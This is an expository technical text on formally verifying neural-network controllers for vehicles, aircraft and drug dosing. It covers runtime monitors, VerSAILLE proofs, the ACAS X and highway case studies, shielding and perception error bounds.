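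Sensor error has the opposite effect on the model monitor, which must accept any reading that some true position could explain to avoid false alarms. If two successive readings may each be wrong by 0.2 m, the monitor must allow a discrepancy of 0.4 m, and a real departure from the model of that size can go undetected. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot observe all their values exactly.

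Strict tests can also fail too often to be useful. Prebet and colleagues found that their highway simulator differed so much from their model that the full environment test would have switched off their safeguard in most situations. They therefore checked only whether the cars' state still satisfied the invariant. This weaker check keeps the safeguard running, but it no longer detects a departure from the model before the invariant fails.

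Error bounds do not help when a sensor misses an object altogether. The laser on VeriPhy's robot detected obstacles about 94% of the time. In the Safe-ROS prototype, the navigation software and the safety system share one laser scanner, so neither can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses. The intended design has separate computers and redundant sensors, which would help as long as the sensors do not miss the same obstacles.

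## Neural networks as refinements of a verified controller

A runtime monitor checks each of a controller's decisions while the car is driving. If the controller is a neural network, engineers may want to know beforehand whether it could ever make a decision that the monitor would reject. Ordinary refinement offers little help with this. An engineer who writes a braking routine knows what each line is for and can turn that knowledge into a gluing invariant. A network's behaviour instead comes from training, which adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the outputs score well on examples or in a simulator. The network is not derived from earlier models, and no part of it corresponds to a rule such as "brake once d falls to v²/8".

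A trained network is still a precisely defined function. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, most often the ReLU, max(0, x). Engineers can therefore compare the finished network directly with a verified model, even though the intermediate design steps are missing.

### Checking every decision in advance

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call their method for this VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope that someone has already proved safe, together with the invariant from that proof. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a controller monitor, as it does for runtime checks. A network verifier then tries to prove, for every possible input, that

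invariant → controller monitor

with the network's output as the new control value. For the one-line car, which must keep its position p above zero and chooses its velocity at least every T seconds, Prebet and colleagues give the formula as

p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0.

Suppose T = 0.5 s and the network has a single ReLU, v⁺ = −max(0, p − 1). Up to p = 1 the car stands still, which is safe. For p > 1, p + Tv⁺ = 0.5p + 0.5, which is positive, so the network passes for every p above zero. If the network is instead v⁺ = −3·max(0, p − 1), the sum for p > 1 becomes 1.5 − 0.5p, which is positive only below p = 3, and the verifier would report p ≥ 3 as a counterexample region. At p = 5, for instance, this network outputs −12 m/s, which could take the car to p = −1 within half a second.

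Checking single decisions is enough to establish safety for unlimited time. Suppose the invariant holds when the network makes a decision. By the formula, the decision passes the monitor, so the envelope allows it too. The envelope's proof shows that the invariant still holds after the motion that follows, when the next decision is due. By induction, it holds after any number of decisions. The network verifier doesn't need to model the car's motion, because the KeYmaera X proof already covers it.

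To state this as a theorem, Teuber and colleagues describe the network g as a hybrid program α_g, which they call its mirror. If no state satisfies both the invariant and the negation of the monitor, then

φ → [(α_g; plant)*]ψ

is valid, where φ is the initial condition and ψ the safety property. The network then refines the envelope wherever the invariant holds. Elsewhere it may do anything, since the system never gets there.

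Other verifiers analyze the network and the physical system together, computing which states the system can reach after each time step. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still defines safety over a fixed number of steps. A cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length, but approximation errors grow with every step, which is why Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, consider guarantees over unlimited time out of reach for such tools.

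VerSAILLE avoids this problem only if someone can supply the envelope and its invariant. For well-studied problems, both may already exist in the literature. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes how to compute them by searching for a set of states that the permitted control actions never leave.

Sirman and colleagues divide the work similarly for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which damages the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. They proved in the theorem prover Rocq that the concentration never exceeds the limit, after any number of doses, if the current concentration plus the peak effect of each new dose stays within the limit. A network verifier then checked this condition for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The theorem covers only the doses that the controller gives, not any drug already in the patient's blood at the start.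 The team did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a network that gave almost no vancomycin would pass the same check.

### Squared speeds

The dosing condition is linear in the network's output, so a standard verifier can check it. Conditions for vehicles usually contain squares, because braking distance depends on v², and standard verifiers could not handle them when Teuber and colleagues did their work. They therefore developed a procedure called Mosaic, which works in four steps:

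1. Divide the input space into regions, so that each region gives one query of the form that standard tools accept.
2. Replace the curved constraints with straight-line bounds.
3. Run a standard verifier on each region.
4. If it finds a counterexample, check whether the straight-line bounds caused it. Near any one input, a ReLU network is just a linear function plus a constant, because each unit is either on or off. Mosaic puts that function in the network's place and gives the original curved constraint to an exact solver.

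Because of the last step, Mosaic reports a network of this type as unsafe only if it violates the formula. The first step reduces the number of queries, which was about 19,000 in the aircraft study, where a simple rewriting of the constraints could have produced up to 39 trillion.

### Two safe networks out of eight

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks that issue the vertical advisories of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The networks should prevent two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, while alerting pilots as rarely as possible. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units, and the previous advisory determines which network is used.

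The team took the envelope and invariant from an earlier proof and assumed the other aircraft flies level. They covered relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
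| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network's advisory changes to a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and six seconds later the aircraft are too close.

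The list of regions is exhaustive, so engineers can use it to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback should take over. The number of regions does not measure how often a pilot would encounter one, because the regions differ in size and some situations are rare.

"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this table. Like earlier researchers, Teuber and colleagues left out the advisory "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is needed. A network that wrongly issued it could therefore still count as safe. When the team let the other aircraft climb or descend, even the two networks counted as safe had counterexamples.

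A further case study shows why good test results are not enough to establish safety. The team trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because the network could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

### Network verification in late 2026

The field's annual competition tracks the progress of general tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, solved 3,108.

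The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but its problems concern small changes to individual images. VerSAILLE has to cover every state in the invariant, which is much harder for a network of the same size. The closest match in the competition is a set of 12 problems about safety certificates that must hold in a system's whole state space. These problems have only two to six state variables, and their networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express among current challenges.

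The second of these challenges is becoming less serious. The competition's new specification format allows nonlinear constraints, and its extended track included 50 nonlinear cruise-control problems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how the winning tool can check an inequality that combines a controller, a model of the motion and a safety certificate. The tool computes a guaranteed lower bound for the whole expression over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. If not, the tool splits the box and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. The certificate can itself be a network, trained together with the controller, so this approach does not need an existing envelope.

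VerSAILLE's theorem assumes that the network verifier makes no mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and nnenum did so 58 times. Teuber and colleagues built their implementation on an earlier version of nnenum. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

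### The highway case

The shared case study for the 2025 edition of ABZ, a conference on formal methods, was a car driven by a neural network on a simulated highway. Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to the single-lane version, concentrating on a car that follows another. In their model, the front car may accelerate or brake at any moment, and the network's car may brake with varying force. This environment is more demanding than the one in the Event-B study of pulling over, where the other cars kept a constant speed.

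Their envelope chooses an acceleration, but the network has three outputs, y₁, y₂ and y₃, for braking, idling and accelerating. The largest output determines the action, and ties go to the slower one. To bridge this difference, the team wrote a second controller, ctrl_NN, which allows any values for the three outputs, derives the acceleration from them and then applies the envelope's safety checks. With ctrl_e for the original controller, they proved the refinement

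model(ctrl_NN) ≤ (y₁ := *; y₂ := *; y₃ := *; model(ctrl_e)).

The three assignments on the right are needed because the original model has no such variables. With this lemma, the safety proof script for the new model was only about a tenth as long as the original one. The lemma provides a safe model that includes the network's outputs, from which the team could derive the formula for the verifier to check, but it does not show that any particular network is safe.

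Before the team could check a network, it found that the supplied networks did not match the written specification. In the specification, "brake" means that the car slows down. In the simulator, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" changed the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. Proofs about the specification could not apply to such a car, so the team trained new networks whose actions set the acceleration directly.

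The first network was unsafe. The team started simulated drives from inputs in the counterexample regions and found 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When they made the front car brake hard, they found 3,593 crashes. Training had rarely included a hard-braking car, because the simulator's other cars almost never brake that way. The network had also learned to rely on full braking power, which the specification does not guarantee.

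For the second network, the team changed the training. In each control cycle, another car started an emergency stop with a probability of 15%, and most drives began in states from which the car could still avoid a crash. They also made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 units. In 1,000 test drives behind braking cars it never crashed. The verifier found thousands of counterexample regions all the same:

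| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the verified situations | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found, normal front car | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, hard-braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Ordinary testing produced no crashes in 1,000 drives, but it missed starting points that led to thousands of crashes. These counts are not crash rates, because the drives that crashed started from states in which the verifier had already found a mistake. They also don't show that the second network is worse, since the team checked it in more kinds of traffic.

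In 221 of the second network's drives, the car crashed even if it braked at once, which the safety proof had ruled out. The simulator caused these crashes because it advances the cars in short steps and treats their speed as constant within each step. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If the simulator uses steps of a tenth of a second and the speed at the start of each step, the car needs 41 m. A car braking from 10 m/s needs only an extra half metre, so a fast car can hit a slower one that it would have missed in reality. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained.

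### Shielding an unsafe network

Engineers can still use an unsafe network if something corrects its decisions. A monitor with a fallback replaces any unsafe action with braking. Networks usually rank their options, so a shield can instead choose the highest-ranked action that passes the safety check. Suppose the network gives accelerating a score of 0.6, idling 0.3 and braking 0.1, and only accelerating fails the check. The monitor would make the car brake, while the shield would choose idling.

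Prebet and colleagues tested both the shield and the monitor on the first network, in 1,000 drives that began in states where a crash was still avoidable. Behind hard-braking cars, the unprotected network crashed in 99.6% of drives. With either protection it never crashed, and its average reward, the simulator's score for good driving, rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The shield idled in 6.3% of time steps and the monitor never did, but this made no difference to the reward. Shielding may matter more in tasks where the fallback sharply lowers the reward or where the network has many actions to choose from.

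Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a runtime enforcer for the same case in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. It runs an ASMETA model alongside the network and overrides the network's action according to a few rules. The main rule makes the car slow down whenever the gap to the car in front is no larger than the RSS distance. A "super safe" alternative uses the gap needed at top speed behind a stationary car instead of the RSS distance. An optional third rule makes the car speed up when the gap is much larger than necessary.

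The cars crashed in 210 of 400 drives without the enforcer and in one of 800 with it. Networks that the case study's organisers had deliberately trained to crash accounted for 200 of the 210 crashes. The ordinary networks crashed 10 times in 200 drives without the enforcer and never with it. The one crash with the enforcer happened on a road with several lanes. The car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and the one in its own lane was not among them until it was too late.

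The effect on speed depends on the rules. The table shows the average distance covered in up to 100 seconds on a single lane, with one decision per second.

| Enforcer | Ordinary network | Network trained to crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | 0.08 km, then a crash |
| Super safe distance | 0.08 km | 1.34 km |
| RSS distance | 0.89 km | 1.47 km |
| RSS distance, and speed up when possible | 1.44 km | 1.47 km |

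With the super safe rule, the ordinary network's car soon fell so far behind that it could no longer observe the car in front. The enforcer is inactive in that situation, and the network alone slowed the car to a standstill. The rule for speeding up prevented this and made the car about 50% faster than without any enforcer.

Bombarda and colleagues' formal evidence is weaker than Prebet and colleagues'. They used a model checker to prove statements such as "if the gap is at most the RSS distance, the next action is to slow down". These proofs confirm that the model follows its own rules, but not that following them prevents collisions. The evidence for that comes from simulated drives. The team also used the networks supplied with the case study, so the "slow down" action can leave a car accelerating.

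### A specification for perception

All these networks receive the positions and speeds of the cars as numbers. On a real road, another network has to extract those numbers from camera images. Hsieh (2023) notes in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* that a common type of image network accepts about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ different images. No known formula over pixels identifies the images that show an obstacle or a lane. Lane markings, for example, look different depending on the light, road surface and paint.

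Hsieh's solution is to draw the boundary of the component elsewhere. If the camera and the network count as one component, its input is the car's true position and its output is an estimate of that position. "Correct" then has a clear meaning, which is that the estimate is close to the truth. In the safety proof, a simple model can stand in for this component, for instance one that returns any value within a certain distance of the truth. The proof has four parts:

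1. The controller preserves an invariant.
2. The model of the surroundings, which covers perception and motion, preserves it too.
3. The invariant implies safety.
4. The real surroundings behave only in ways that the model allows.

The fourth part is a refinement, and nobody can prove it for a camera on a real road. Hsieh therefore uses an approximate abstraction instead. He constructs the model so that the first three parts hold, then estimates from data how often reality differs from the model.

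Because the model is built to suit the proof, it can allow large errors where they are harmless. In the first section, the car started to brake when its distance reading fell to v²/8 + 2 m. This is safe as long as the reading is never more than 2 m too long. Readings that are too short only make the car brake early, so the model doesn't need to limit how short they can be.

We can write such a bound as what researchers call a perception contract. It might assume daylight and a clean lens, and guarantee that no reading is more than 2 m too long. The planner can rely on it just as it relies on a contract for the brakes.

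Hsieh applied approximate abstractions to a lane-following car, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn, and a formation of drones. He measured the abstractions' accuracy in detailed simulators. Given the highway case, the results call for caution because they come from simulated images.

Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, this generator receives the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the resulting image. Together they form a single network with only five inputs, and a verifier can check whether the estimate matches the distance for every input in a given range. A successful check covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but a real camera may record scenes that the generator never produces.

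### What a measured error bound guarantees

Suppose the engineers test the 2 m bound on 3,000 independently chosen images and find no violation. If a fraction q of all such images violated the bound, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once q exceeds about 0.001. So they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 1,000 violates the bound.

This is a statement about single images, but the safety proof needs the bound to hold throughout a drive. At ten readings per second, a ten-minute drive uses 6,000 of them. If one reading in 1,000 is a violation, a drive will have six violations on average. To show that the chance of any violation during the drive is at most one in 1,000, the engineers could show that the chance per reading is at most one in 6 million. That would take about 18 million independent test images without a violation. A car can record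 that many in 500 hours, but consecutive images are almost identical, so it would have to drive for much longer to collect independent ones.

The result implies that, if all the other assumptions hold, the chance that the car passes the mark is at most the chance of a violation during the drive. The actual chance may be much lower, because a single reading that is 5 m too long does no harm when the car is still 200 m from the mark.

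The average failure rate can also hide conditions in which the network always fails. If one image in 1,000 shows fog, a network that fails on every foggy image and no others has a failure rate of 0.1%. On a foggy day, every reading is wrong and the proof offers no protection. The estimate also does not apply to places or weather that the test images did not represent. If the network fails to detect the mark, there is no reading whose error could be measured, so the engineers have to count these cases as violations too.

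### Whether this is enough for certification

Such a guarantee is arguably too weak for certifying a car. Hsieh cites an estimate that test drives alone would have to cover about 8.8 billion miles to show that autonomous cars match the record of human drivers, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Formal proof was supposed to avoid testing on this scale, but the 18 million images bring back part of the burden. The aviation supplement DO-333 requires applicants to justify every assumption, and it is hard to justify the assumption that a set of images represents all the roads a car will meet. A network that cannot cope with fog also fails in every car of the same model at once, whereas worn brakes endanger only one car.

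Every safety argument for a physical machine depends on measurements. The figure of 4 m/s² for the brakes also comes from tests. If engineers reject measured bounds for perception, they must test the whole car instead, which is far less efficient. Human driving leads to about one death in 92 million miles, so test drives produce very little evidence per mile, whereas every image with a known true distance tests the bound. The proof also shows which errors matter, so engineers can concentrate on readings that are too long. They can measure performance in fog separately and, if the results are poor, exclude fog in the contract's assumption, so that the car may not drive itself in fog. A second sensor with different weaknesses, such as radar, can reduce the remaining risk, although engineers would need evidence that the two sensors rarely fail together.

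The reply is a good argument for measured bounds over testing the whole car, but it is still difficult to show that the test data are representative. A measured bound could reasonably support approval for a limited set of roads and weather conditions, with a second sensor as backup, but it would be much too weak for a car meant to drive anywhere.
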